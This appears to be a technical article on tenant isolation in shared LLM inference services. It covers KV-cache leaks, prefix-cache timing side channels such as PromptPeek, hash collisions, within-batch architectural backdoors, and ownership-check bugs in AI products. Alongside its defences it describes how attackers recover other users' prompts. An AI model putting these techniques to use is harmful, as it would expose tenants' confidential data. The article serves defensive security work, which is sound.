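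To measure this, Wang and colleagues built 248 scenarios from real messages to an online medical service. Five language models acted as judges, counting a case as a hidden downgrade when the altered reply recommended less urgent care but still seemed to fit the patient's question. The rate ranged from 5.2% to 41.1%, depending on the model tested and the judge. For one small Llama model, it was 5.2% with one judge and 31.9% with another. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but every judge found hidden downgrades in every model.

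In these experiments, the researchers changed the table entries directly. They also tried real Rowhammer faults on a desktop computer with an older type of memory and an engine that ran on the CPU instead of a GPU. Three of ten attempts, each lasting up to 90 minutes, exposed the victim's text. Eight of another ten altered the victim's reply.

These success rates overstate the danger to a commercial service. The researchers paused the engine while they attacked the memory, and used a special operating system module to place the table on a vulnerable spot. Without that module, the placement worked in only 36 of 302 tries. The attacker also needs a program running on the same physical machine. On a busy server, where earlier traffic has shuffled the free blocks, nobody can reliably predict whose block a flipped number will point to. The team also did not carry out the full attack on GPU memory,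 where vLLM now keeps the table by default for most models it runs on a GPU.

vLLM's developers nevertheless confirmed the weakness as a vulnerability in September 2026. They and the developers of Sonar, an engine derived from vLLM, wrote patches that keep a second record of which blocks the scheduler assigned to each request. The engine compares the table with this record before using an entry, and refuses to continue if they differ. Both patches stopped all the corrupted entries in the tests. The same comparison could catch an ordinary software bug that overwrites part of the table, which seems a likelier event than a Rowhammer attack.

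### What each remedy stops

None of the remedies that keep tenants on the same engine handles every fault well:

| Remedy | Unwritten blocks, as in the GLM-5.3 leak | Late writes | Changed block table | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing blocks before reuse | Stops the leak, but the answer is still wrong | No | No | Extra writing to memory |
| Ownership tag stored in each block | Yes, if the tag arrives with the data | Only if the late write also changes the tag | Yes | Changes to the fastest code in the engine |
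| Checksum after transfer | Yes, if it covers every block that decode will read | Only writes that arrive before the check | No | Reading the cache again on both servers |
| Waiting for transfers to end | No | Yes | No | Memory that nobody can use in the meantime |
| Second record of assignments | No | No | Yes | A comparison on the path of every request |
| Separate engine or part of a GPU | Yes, between tenants | Yes, between tenants | Yes, between tenants | Idle hardware and extra copies of the model |

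#### Clearing and tagging blocks

Clearing is rare, though it seems to take little time. An H100 GPU can move about 3.35 terabytes a second to or from its memory, so writing zeros over the dispatcher's 1.17 gigabytes takes about a third of a millisecond. With ordinary attention, the model reads all of that data again for every token of the reply. For a 500-token reply, clearing it once would add about 0.2% to that traffic. A real engine must also finish clearing before new data arrives, which complicates the scheduling, but speed alone is a weak reason not to do it.

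A cleared block still produces a bad answer. A key made of zeros gets a score of 0, and softmax gives every score some weight, so the model would treat the empty slots as part of the prompt. The freight company would receive nonsense, but none of the law firm's text. Clearing also doesn't protect against a late write, which may arrive after the zeros.

Each block could carry a tag naming the request that wrote its data, so that decode could detect unwritten blocks. In the small example, D2 to D5 would still have the tag of A's request when decode read them for B. The tag would have to arrive with the data, because if decode wrote B's tag when it reserved the blocks, all five would look correct. The tag would take negligible space, perhaps 8 bytes for a block of about 2 megabytes, but the check would have to run inside the attention code, which engineers tune heavily for speed.

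#### Checksums

A checksum is a short number computed from a longer piece of data, and it almost always changes if the data changes. SGLang has an option that makes decode check the cache it receives using a checksum. Cornelißen notes that this option is off by default because of the extra work and doesn't yet support every type of model.

Which blocks the checksum covers matters as much as whether it is enabled. If prefill wrote one block and both servers computed the checksum over that block alone, the checksums would match even though the other four blocks were never checked. The check also misses any write that lands after it runs.

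#### Waiting for transfers to end

The direct remedy for late writes is to keep a cancelled request's blocks out of the pool until the prefill server confirms it has stopped writing. It is hard to decide what to do with the blocks if the confirmation never comes, perhaps because the server has crashed.

The llm-d guide describes how such waiting can tie up memory on the prefill side. If a decode server disappears before the transfer begins, a prefill server using Mooncake or MORI keeps the request's cache for 300 seconds by default. vLLM's default for a similar case is 480 seconds. SGLang with NIXL has no time limit, so the memory can stay occupied until somebody restarts the server. The 24-gigabyte cache in the earlier example has room for about 20 requests of the dispatcher's size. If each abandoned request held its memory for 300 seconds, one every 15 seconds would fill the cache.

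A time limit solves this only if no write can arrive after it expires. When the decode server times out waiting for a slow prefill server and returns the blocks to the pool, the prefill server may still be sending data. The decode server has to cut the connection, or withdraw the sender's permission to write, before it reuses the memory. This may interrupt other requests on the same connection, but it is better for a few requests to fail than for data to leak.

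#### Separate engines and split GPUs

A provider can also give each tenant its own engine, with its own pool of blocks. Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong block number then leads only to a block belonging to the same tenant. Several engines can share one GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, for example, divides an H100 into up to seven parts, each with its own share of the memory and processing units.

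Dividing a GPU among tenants wastes memory, mostly because each part needs its own copy of the model's weights. Suppose the weights take up 8 gigabytes. An undivided GPU with 80 gigabytes has 72 left for the KV cache, enough for about 560,000 tokens at 128 kilobytes each. If the GPU is split into seven parts of 10 gigabytes, each tenant has only 2 gigabytes left, enough for about 15,600 tokens, and all seven together have room for fewer than 110,000. A tenant whose part is full can't borrow memory from one that is idle. For Kimi K2.5, running a separate engine for each tenant takes at least eight GPUs per tenant.

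For most services, the sensible minimum is to check capacity at start-up, compare the blocks written with the blocks reserved, and end cancelled transfers safely. These measures cost little compared with a second set of GPUs. A hospital or a law firm may have good reasons to pay for its own engine as well, but it would still need the same checks, because a late write could otherwise put one client's contract into an answer about another's.

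## What shared caches and batches reveal to other users

Prefix caching can reveal information about a tenant even when the engine sends every block to the right request. A prompt that begins with the same text as another tenant's recent prompt gets its first token sooner. This timing difference is a side channel, an indirect signal from which someone can infer hidden data.

Suppose the law firm begins its prompts with a confidential contract template of about 2,000 tokens, and someone at the freight company has a copy. If that person sends the template to the same service, the reply may start after about 33 milliseconds instead of 150, the difference Addagada measured on a small model. The reply contains none of the firm's text, but the sender learns from its speed that another customer has used the template recently. That alone may be useful to know if the template was written for a secret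 takeover.

### Why a block hash has no owner

In most language models, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that start with the same tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens, as Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*. The engine can reuse them even when the prompts come from different users.

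To find matching blocks quickly, the engine labels each one with a hash, a short number computed from its contents. Addagada writes the scheme as

h₀ = H(tokens of block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j)

where H is the hash function. Each hash includes the previous one, so hⱼ depends on all the text from the start of the prompt to the end of block j. If two prompts share their first 40 tokens and a block holds 16, then h₀ and h₁ match, h₂ differs, and the engine reuses 32 tokens. The same 16 tokens after a different opening get a different hash, which is correct because their keys and values differ too.

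The formula contains only tokens, so equal text always gives equal hashes. The freight company's request can therefore match the law firm's blocks as easily as its own.

To reconstruct free text from cache matches, an attacker would have to guess all 16 tokens of a block at once, and with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens there are about 10⁸³ combinations. But Addagada points out that many business prompts follow a template in which only one field is unknown. An eight-digit account number has only 10⁸ possible values, and an attacker can check with a single request whether a particular number is in the cache, regardless of how large the blocks are.

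### What researchers have inferred

The best-known attack, PromptPeek, recovered whole prompts from a shared cache. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, ran SGLang on one GPU with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and gave the attacker only an ordinary user's access. The attack relied on the order of replies rather than their exact timing. At the time, SGLang by default served the waiting request with the longest cached opening first, so requests with a correct guess were answered before those with wrong ones.

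The attack reportedly succeeded 99% of the time when the attacker knew the template and wanted the user's entries, 98% when the attacker knew the entries and wanted the template, and 95% when the attacker knew neither. These rates include partial recoveries. Without prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 899 of 1,000 instruction prompts but only 56 of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts, and it needed an average of 126 to 212 requests per token, depending on the type of prompt. An attacker who knew the template needed far fewer requests. In one example, 60 requests recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height.

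PromptPeek needs the victim's blocks to stay in memory throughout the attack. With more than 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request a second, it recovered shorter text because the engine discarded blocks to make room. Wu and colleagues didn't test a commercial service, where the attacker's request might also reach a different GPU from the victim's.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found that the mainstream engines, including SGLang, now take waiting requests in order of arrival by default, which removes the ordering signal. Response times still differ, though. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OptiLeak*, argue that the high request counts in earlier studies understate the risk, because those studies looked for new attacks rather than efficient ones.

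Gu, Li and colleagues tested commercial services for shared caches in the second half of 2024. They compared the time to the first token for recently submitted text and new text, taking 250 samples per test. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted models, reports that the audit found prompt caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of the eight, including OpenAI, shared the cache across users. The audit detected this sharing, but recovering another user's prompt would require much more.

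Most providers have since restricted sharing to one account or organisation, according to Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*. In November and December 2025, Fahey tested three of them directly and through OpenRouter, a relay that gives its customers access to many providers. A relay normally forwards requests under its own credentials, so a provider sees all the relay's customers as one organisation. The tests used random prompts of 4,096 tokens, which no other customer could have sent by chance:

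| Provider | Two accounts, direct access | Two accounts through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter with each customer's own provider key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Sharing in every test that reported cache use | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Sharing, visible in response times | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Sharing in 4.8% of requests | No sharing found |

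The OpenAI figure is below Fahey's threshold for a positive result, but with random prompts, even a few matches between accounts are hard to explain without a shared cache. For Groq and OpenAI, the evidence came from the usage data returned with each reply, not from response times. Providers charge less for cached tokens and report how many there were, so customers can measure cache use more precisely from that count than from response times.

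Relays still had this problem in 2026. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source relay programs with OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. When customers shared a credential, all five programs let one customer detect another's cached text. The paper also found cache matches between customers on OpenRouter for 12 of 28 model labels, and those 12 labels carried about a third of the eligible traffic.

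A match shows that some customer behind the same credential sent the text, but not which one. Recovering unknown text was much harder than confirming known text. On one commercial route, the researchers recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted. However, that text had only 65,536 possible versions.

Relays cannot always keep their customers' caches separate by opening more provider accounts. Anthropic separates caches by workspace on its direct interface and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with 101 customers has to put at least two of them in the same workspace, where they share a cache.

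### Separate hashes for each tenant

The direct remedy is to add a secret tenant value, called a salt, to the first hash:

h₀ = H(σ, tokens of block 0)

Here σ is the tenant's salt. Each later hash includes the one before it, so a different salt changes the whole chain. If the law firm and the freight company send identical text, neither matches the other's blocks, but each can still reuse its own.

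vLLM accepts a salt with every request. The application has to set it from the tenant's verified credential and discard any value the client supplies. If the salt were simply the tenant's name and clients could choose it, someone at the freight company could enter the law firm's name and search its cache. Addagada avoids predictable salts by computing each one from the tenant's identity and a key that only the server holds, which takes one short calculation per request.

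Giving each account its own salt doesn't separate the people who share that account. A relay's customers need different salts, and two teams at a law firm may too if they work for opposing clients. The provider can't see these boundaries, so Sun and Xiao recommend that the relay or application tell the provider which users to separate.

The disadvantage of giving each tenant a separate salt is that tenants can no longer share cached text that isn't secret. If a provider puts the same system prompt before every conversation, the engine has to compute and store it again for each tenant. Addagada proposes adding the salt only where the private text begins. For a prompt with 2,000 public tokens followed by 119 private ones, the engine would recompute 8 of 133 blocks and keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by caching. vLLM's salt can't yet do this because it always applies from the first block.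 Sun and colleagues modelled a similar split with 5,713 recorded requests and found that it raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

### Sharing only text that seems harmless

Fully separating users' caches can slow a service noticeably. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one. If the first token normally takes half a second, separation adds 42 to 195 milliseconds on the larger model.

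Separating users' caches loses more reuse when users have more text in common. In one collection of multi-turn chats, the cache reuse rate was 31% within each user's own text and only 9% between users. In a set of task prompts, it was 0% within each user's text and 63% between users. A chat service therefore loses relatively little by separating its users, but a service whose users all fill in the same prompt template loses a lot.

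Chu and colleagues built SafeKV to share some cached text between users and keep the rest private. It treats every new block as private until the text passes a series of checks, which run in the background so the user doesn't wait for them. Fixed rules check for email addresses, phone numbers, identity numbers and words the operator has listed. A small language model then checks for less obvious personal information, and a large one checks the uncertain cases in context. Compared with fully separating users' caches, SafeKV cut the delay to the first token by up to 41%.

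If SafeKV wrongly keeps harmless text private, the engine only repeats some work, but if it wrongly allows sharing of sensitive text, other tenants can match that text until a monitor detects an unusual pattern of reuse and makes the block private again. The monitor can interrupt a long reconstruction, but someone testing a single account number gets the answer before it reacts.

Several of PromptPeek's developers later built a finer filter, *CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which marks individual tokens as sensitive and shares the text around them. A single name can make a block of 16 or more tokens unshareable, but CachePrune leaves out only the name. In a set of search questions with retrieved passages, the user's own words made up 8.8% of the prompt, and a detector of personal information marked only 0.2% of the whole prompt as sensitive.

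The remaining pieces can appear anywhere in a later prompt. If the text before them differs, their stored keys and values are only approximately right, so CachePrune recomputes the tokens that depend most on the surrounding text. Sharing made the first token arrive up to 4.5 times sooner, with little change in answer quality.

CachePrune can use different detectors, including rules that users write. If the detector misses a sensitive token, that token can leak directly. If it marks too many tokens, the shared pieces become shorter and less useful, although they also reveal less about what is missing. Even with perfect marking, the surrounding words contain clues about the hidden ones. In the developers' tests, an attack that tried to fill the gaps recovered 2.2% of the hidden items exactly and 6.4% in meaning.

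Detectors of personal information are a poor fit for a law firm because they can miss confidential sentences that contain no name or number. For example, "The buyer will withdraw if the port refuses the licence" may be the most confidential sentence in the file.

### Where the saved time goes

A provider could also share everything and hide the speed difference, for example by delaying each reply that used the cache until it would have been ready without the cache. Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026 that this isn't enough, because the saved work also speeds up the requests queued behind that one.

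An engine processes a limited number of tokens in each step and starts the next step as soon as the last one ends. If a cache match lets a request skip 1,024 tokens of prefill, each request queued behind it moves forward by the full 1,024 tokens. On an otherwise idle vLLM engine, all 16 requests queued behind such a match finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

A cache match that saves only a few tokens can also make a request finish a whole step earlier. Suppose a step holds 2,048 tokens and two waiting requests need 2,064. The last 16 tokens have to wait for the next step, so the second request finishes a step later, about 156 milliseconds in these tests. If the cache already holds 16 of the tokens, both requests fit into one step. An attacker can therefore learn about a match from the timing of other requests, even if the provider perfectly disguises the timing of the request that matched.

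Sun and Xiao measured the leak using a score called advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of giving that answer when it isn't. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0. A single attempt had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more when recorded customer traffic ran at up to half the engine's capacity.

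They also tested published defences. One of these, described by Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) in *CacheSolidarity*, allows the first match between tenants and then flags the block, so that later matches stop there. The flags themselves turned out to leak:

| Defence | What an attacker can still detect | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the timing of the matching request | The saving passed to later requests | 0.96–0.99 |
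| Random delays with a standard deviation of 20 ms, under load | The steps in which later requests finish | 0.99–1.00 |
| CacheSolidarity | The first match, and where the flags are | 0.97–0.98 |
| SafeKV and CachePrune | Any text that stays shared | Not tested separately |
| A salt for each tenant | Nothing through this channel | 0 |

Longer random delays could bring the advantage down to 0.1, but they would have to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply, which is more time than the cache saves.

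Sun and Xiao also proved a general limit. If tenants benefit from each other's cached text, they must receive something sooner or more cheaply, and an attacker can observe the same benefit. Let ε be the largest advantage the provider allows, k the number of other accounts that sent the text, and R the longest possible wait. The average time a tenant gains from that text is then at most

R × k × ε

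With a maximum wait of 2 seconds, five other accounts and an allowed advantage of 0.01, the gain is at most 100 milliseconds. If the allowed advantage is zero, tenants save no time from each other's text. The provider can still save computing work by sharing if it holds each reply until the time it would have been ready without sharing.

The experiments have narrower limits than the proof. The attacker must already have the candidate text, and learns only whether it is in the cache. The victim's blocks must still be cached, and providers say they keep them for five minutes to 24 hours. The attack works best when no other request reaches the engine during a short window, and at high load it often failed because the engine had already discarded the blocks. With four engines and a router that ignored the cache, the attacker's advantage for a 1,024-token text fell to between 0.02 and 0.11. Routers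 that send similar prompts to the same engine, which providers use to increase cache reuse, raised it to between 0.60 and 0.71.

Sun and Xiao did not measure any commercial service. The large providers already prevent this attack between their direct customers by keeping each organisation's cache separate. The attack matters more for relays, for companies with several confidential teams under one account, and for operators who run vLLM for many tenants without setting a cache salt.

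Some sharing can still be reasonable despite their proof. If every customer of an assistant gets the same published system prompt, a match reveals only that somebody uses the assistant. A match on a retrieved document can reveal more, even if the document is public, because the choice of document depends on the user's question. In 85% to 97% of cases in one test, an attacker who knew when the victim asked a question could tell which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The safest text to share is an opening that the provider wrote and sends for every customer.

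### When different texts get the same hash

Hashes can also cause a leak when two different texts get the same hash, which is called a collision. The engine then reuses the keys and values of the wrong text. In February 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed a weakness of this type as CVE-2025-25183.

vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, whose designers aimed for speed rather than resistance to deliberate collisions. The first block has no previous hash, so vLLM used Python's empty value, None, in its place. In older versions of Python, the hash of None usually changed whenever the program restarted. From Python 3.12 it is a constant, so an attacker could calculate block hashes in advance and search for two texts that collide.

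Accidental collisions are extremely unlikely because the hash has 64 bits, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. A service that looked up a billion blocks a day among 100,000 stored ones would expect one accidental match in roughly 500 years. The danger was that somebody could deliberately plant a text with the same hash as an opening other customers were likely to send. The replies to those customers would then depend on the planted text.

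Version 0.7.2 fixed the predictable starting value, so up-to-date engines don't have this flaw. vLLM also supports SHA-256, a slower hash function designed to make deliberate collisions infeasible. An operator who switches a shared service to a faster hash function should check that it resists deliberate collisions as well as SHA-256 does.

### Leaks within a batch

The model processes the requests in a batch together, and the mask normally keeps them from influencing each other. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) reports an exception in models that contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them.

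In some mixture-of-experts models, each expert accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's. If two tokens have the same priority and only one place is left, their order in the batch decides which one the expert drops. Identical tokens can produce such a tie, so an attacker who sees the effect on their own output can confirm a guess about the victim's text.

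This attack requires detailed knowledge of the model and control over which requests share the victim's batch, neither of which an ordinary customer has. It also depends on experts dropping tokens. Engines such as vLLM and SGLang generally process every token that the model assigns to an expert, so the attack doesn't work in their usual configurations.

Other requests in a batch can still affect an answer slightly. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size differs, which changes the rounding and occasionally the next token. Special code can prevent this, but Sun and Xiao note that vLLM 0.26, the version they tested, lacks it. These rounding differences are a much weaker signal than a dropped token.

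A model that has been tampered with is a more serious risk. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows that changes to a model's structure can let data pass between requests in the same batch. An attacker who makes such a change can read other users' inputs and outputs and control the replies they receive. Checking user input and separating prefix caches don't help, because the leak is part of the model's own calculation.

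As a defence, the researchers developed a check to run before anyone uses the model. It traces how data flows through the model's structure and can prove that no user's input affects another user's output in the same batch. Providers can prevent altered structures by loading only weights into an engine's own, trusted version of a known model. Providers that run customers' model code need either this kind of check or a separate engine for each customer's model.

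## Matching every request to the right user

The most common way for one user to reach another's data is probably an ordinary web programming mistake that doesn't involve the model. The server accepts a valid record number without checking who owns the record, as when the dispatcher submits 20417, the number of the law firm's contract. Security engineers call this an insecure direct object reference.

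### One conversation number, two users

Suppose the assistant's database contains these two rows, with the freight company as tenant 12 and the law firm as tenant 31:

| Conversation | Tenant | User | First message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58212 | 12 | Dispatcher | Is the Rotterdam order still late? |
| 58213 | 31 | Solicitor | Summarise the attached contract |

The dispatcher's program asks to continue conversation 58213. Perhaps a bug added 1 to the number, or perhaps somebody at the freight company is trying out numbers. A faulty application sends the database this query, written in the common database language SQL:

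```sql
SELECT * FROM conversations
WHERE id = 58213;
```

The number is well formed and the conversation exists, so the database returns the conversation. The application may then leak the old messages by showing them on the dispatcher's screen. It also copies them into the next prompt as conversation history, so even if the screen stays empty, the dispatcher can ask what the conversation was about and get a summary of the contract.

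The corrected query requires both the record and the tenant to match:

```sql
SELECT * FROM conversations
WHERE id = 58213
  AND tenant_id = 12;
```

No row meets both conditions, so the database returns nothing. The application should reply "not found", exactly as it would for a number that doesn't exist. Replying "access denied" would confirm that a conversation with that number exists.

The tenant condition doesn't separate two solicitors at the same firm who work for opposing clients. For private conversations, the query also has to include the user or check a list of people the owner has shared the conversation with.

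Developers need to repeat the condition in every operation that renames, deletes, exports or edits a record. If a service has 60 such operations and developers remember the condition 99% of the time, the chance that at least one operation lacks it is about 45%.

### A database rule for when the application forgets

Some databases can add the ownership condition themselves. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the feature is called row-level security:

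```sql
ALTER TABLE conversations ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE conversations FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY same_tenant ON conversations
USING (tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant_id')::int);
```

The application tells the database which tenant it is working for at the start of each transaction, a group of queries that belong together:

```sql
SET LOCAL app.tenant_id = '12';
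```

PostgreSQL now applies the rule to every query on the table, so even the faulty lookup for conversation 58213 returns nothing. The rule also covers writes, so a request from the freight company can't create a row labelled as the law firm's. If the application doesn't set a tenant, the query fails with an error instead of returning every tenant's rows.

The word LOCAL limits the setting to one transaction. Applications keep a pool of open database connections and reuse them, because opening a new one takes time. Without LOCAL, the setting would stay on the connection after the dispatcher's request finished. If the solicitor's request then used that connection without setting its own tenant, the database would enforce the rule for the wrong company.

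Row rules have exceptions that are easy to overlook. PostgreSQL exempts a table's owner unless the developers add the FORCE line, and it always exempts administrators. A view, which is a stored query, normally runs with the rights of its owner, so a view owned by an administrator can return every tenant's rows. The rule above also relies on the application to set the right tenant, so an attacker who could run SQL through the application's connection could change the setting.

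### Where the tenant number comes from

Both the corrected query and the row rule depend on the number 12 being right. The application has to take it from the credential issued at login. The server can verify that credential, usually by checking a digital signature that becomes invalid if the tenant inside the credential is changed.

A tenant number in the body of the request has no such protection, because the client program can write anything there. The same is true of a sentence in the prompt, such as "I work for the law firm". The model's output is also an unsuitable source for the tenant number, because it depends on everything in the prompt, including documents that other people wrote. Even without an attack, if a model copied the wrong tenant number once in 10,000 requests, a service with a million requests a day would make about 100 mistakes daily. When a model fills in the details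 of a database search, the application should leave the tenant number out of the fields the model completes and add it afterwards.

A consultant who works for both companies has to choose between them and send that choice in a request. The server can check the choice against a list of the consultant's memberships before issuing a credential for that tenant. Tasks that run overnight, when nobody is logged in, also need a tenant. The application can record it from the user's verified login when they schedule the task.

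### The Meta AI flaw

In December 2024, a security researcher found a missing ownership check in Meta AI, Meta's chat assistant and image generator. Sandeep (2025), in *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts*, explains that a request to edit a generated image included a number identifying a set of images. Meta's server did not check whether that set belonged to the logged-in user. Someone who supplied the number for another user's set could get those images and the prompt behind them.

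The fault was in a function for changing images, which a developer might not think of as a way to read anything. TechRadar's *Bug that would expose user AI prompts and responses patched* says it affected prompts and responses in general, but Sandeep's technical account covers only generated media. Sandeep doesn't estimate how many users were at risk, though the flaw could in principle expose any user's generated images.

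Sandeep reported the flaw on 26 December. Meta deployed a temporary fix on 24 January 2025 and paid a $10,000 reward, and Sandeep dates the full fix to 24 April. Meta found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw. The remedy was to add the missing check, which compares the owner of the images with the user making the request.

### Why unguessable numbers are not enough

According to Sandeep, Meta's numbers were guessable because they followed a predictable format. A service can avoid this by using random identifiers. One common type contains 122 random bits, which gives about 5.3 × 10³⁶ possible values. If a service stored a billion conversations and an attacker tried a million identifiers a second, the attacker would need about 170 trillion years on average to find one of them.

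People can also learn an identifier without guessing it. Meta's numbers, for example, appeared in links that users had shared. Identifiers also end up in browser histories, server logs and screenshots, and an employee who leaves a company may still have them in old emails. A service that relies on random numbers to protect data is therefore using them as passwords, even though it displays them in the address bar.

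In July 2026, conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude appeared in Google's search results. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*, reports that users had created links to these chats with the "share" feature, and that some chats reportedly contained names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The links were hard to guess, as Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* points out, but search engines could index them once somebody posted them where a crawler could find them.

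The users in that case had asked for a link that worked without a login, so no ownership check failed, though many probably expected only the recipient to read the chat. For records that nobody has chosen to share, the server has to check that the requester is the owner, even when the identifier is random. Random identifiers are a useful second layer of protection because, if a check is forgotten, an attacker can reach only the records whose identifiers have leaked.

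### Asana's AI connector

Asana sells software for managing projects. On 1 May 2025, it launched a connector based on the Model Context Protocol, which let customers search their Asana data from AI assistants. On 4 June, Asana discovered a bug that could let users of the connector see other organisations' data.

Asana estimated that the fault affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The data at risk included task details, comments, team information and uploaded files. UpGuard (2025) reports that no outside attack was involved and that the exposure stayed within the connector user's permissions. That limit is only partly reassuring, because a user's permissions in one organisation shouldn't give access to another organisation's data.

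TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* concludes the connector leaked data for a month, which assumes the bug was there from launch. Asana took the connector offline from 5 to 17 June and contacted the affected organisations. Lyons, of the technology news site The Register, found no details of the coding error in Asana's incident report. A missing tenant condition would fit the symptoms, but so would a badly keyed cache or a mixed-up connection.

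The connector was a new way to reach data that Asana's main application already protected. It needed the same ownership checks as the main application, and developers may have to write such checks again for each new access route. A row rule in the database would apply to the connector's queries automatically, provided that the connector used an account that wasn't exempt from the rule and set the right tenant.

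### Replies on the wrong connection

A service can look up the right record for a user and still send back another user's. This happened to ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that connected OpenAI's servers to Redis. OpenAI kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast data store, to reduce the load on its main database.

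The library kept a pool of connections and reused each one after a request had finished. Replies came back along a connection in the order of the requests, so the library matched the next reply to the next request. A cancellation at the wrong moment broke this order. With the dispatcher and the solicitor as users, the fault would work like this:

1. The server sends a request for the solicitor's account details along a connection.
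2. Something cancels the request before the server has read the reply, and the connection goes back into the pool.
3. The server uses the same connection to request the dispatcher's account details.
4. The solicitor's reply is still first in line, so the server reads it and shows it to the dispatcher.

The cancellation plays the same part here as in the late writes between SGLang servers.

Usually, the leftover reply had the wrong type for the new request, and the user saw an error. But when both requests expected the same type, the data looked valid. Type checks hid how serious the fault was, because they turned most mix-ups into ordinary errors and let the harmful ones through.

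The bug became common at 1 a.m. Pacific time, when a change to OpenAI's servers caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users saw the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of someone else's new conversation. OpenAI found that the bug may also have exposed payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. This included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. Some subscription emails went to the wrong people. OpenAI believed that extremely few users had their data seen by someone else, since another user had to open one of those emails or visit a particular account page at the right time.

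OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and sent the library's maintainers a patch. The repair took several discussions and attempted fixes, according to selfboot.cn (2023). OpenAI also added a check that data from Redis matches the user who requested it.

The second check is the more general remedy because it works whatever caused the mix-up. If every stored record includes its owner's number, the server can compare that number with the credential just before using the data. A row rule in the main database would not have helped, because the wrong data came from the copy in Redis. Servers should also close a connection if a request ends before they have read its reply, since opening a new one takes a few milliseconds.

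### Caches of finished answers

Redis held user information, but an AI service can also store complete answers and reuse them when a question is repeated. It stores each answer under a key and returns it when a new request produces the same key. This skips the model entirely, whereas prefix caching saves only part of the computation.

Suppose the key contains only the question. The solicitor asks "What are our payment terms?" and the service stores the answer. When the dispatcher types the same words, the service returns the law firm's terms. The dispatcher can read them directly in the reply, without measuring response times as someone attacking a prefix cache would have to.

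The key has to include everything that could make the right answer different:

| Missing from the key | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Tenant | The freight company gets the law firm's payment terms |
| Permissions | A driver gets an answer about salaries that the service prepared for a finance manager |
| Model version | A customer gets an answer from a model trained on another customer's private files |
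| Conversation history | "And the second one?" gets an answer about somebody else's list |
| Document version | The dispatcher reads yesterday's delivery status |

Permissions matter because many services check the cache before they search for documents. At that point, the driver's question and the manager's look identical. They would lead to different prompts only after retrieval, when the service adds the documents that each may read. The key could be

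key = H(tenant, user or permissions, model version, settings, document version, conversation)

where H is a hash function and the conversation includes the latest question. The parts also need clear boundaries. If the application simply joins the numbers, tenant 12 with user 3 and tenant 1 with user 23 both become "123".

Portkey, a company whose gateway forwards requests to AI models, had a fault of this general kind in July 2025. While fixing other problems in its cache, it introduced a bug that made different requests collide. Portkey told customers in *Cache Collision (Now Resolved)* (2025) that the collisions did not cross accounts or separate sections of the cache, and that it had reverted the change. But one account can serve all the users of a customer's application, and Portkey didn't say whether any of those users had received each other's answers.

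### Caches that match by meaning

An exact cache misses when somebody asks the same thing in other words. A semantic cache instead turns each question into an embedding and looks for a stored question with a similar one. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |u| is the length of the embedding u, treated as an arrow in space. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the service returns the stored answer.

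Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example. The dispatcher has asked "Is Rotterdam order 48213 late?" and the cache has stored the answer with the embedding (2, 3, 6). Four other people then ask questions:

| Who asks | New question | Embedding | Similarity | Is the stored answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitor at the law firm | Is the Rotterdam contract late? | (2, 6, 3) | 0.82 | No |
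| Dispatcher's colleague | Has Rotterdam order 48213 been delayed? | (1, 2, 2) | 0.95 | Yes |
| Another colleague | Is Rotterdam order 48231 late? | (3, 2, 6) | 0.98 | No |
| Clerk at a rival freight company | Is Rotterdam order 48213 late? | (2, 3, 6) | 1.00 | No |

With a loose threshold of 0.80, the solicitor receives the freight company's delivery news in reply to a question about a contract. A threshold of 0.90 prevents that, but the clerk at the rival company, whose order has the same number, still gets the dispatcher's answer. At 0.97, the cache fails to match the only question it should and wrongly matches two others.

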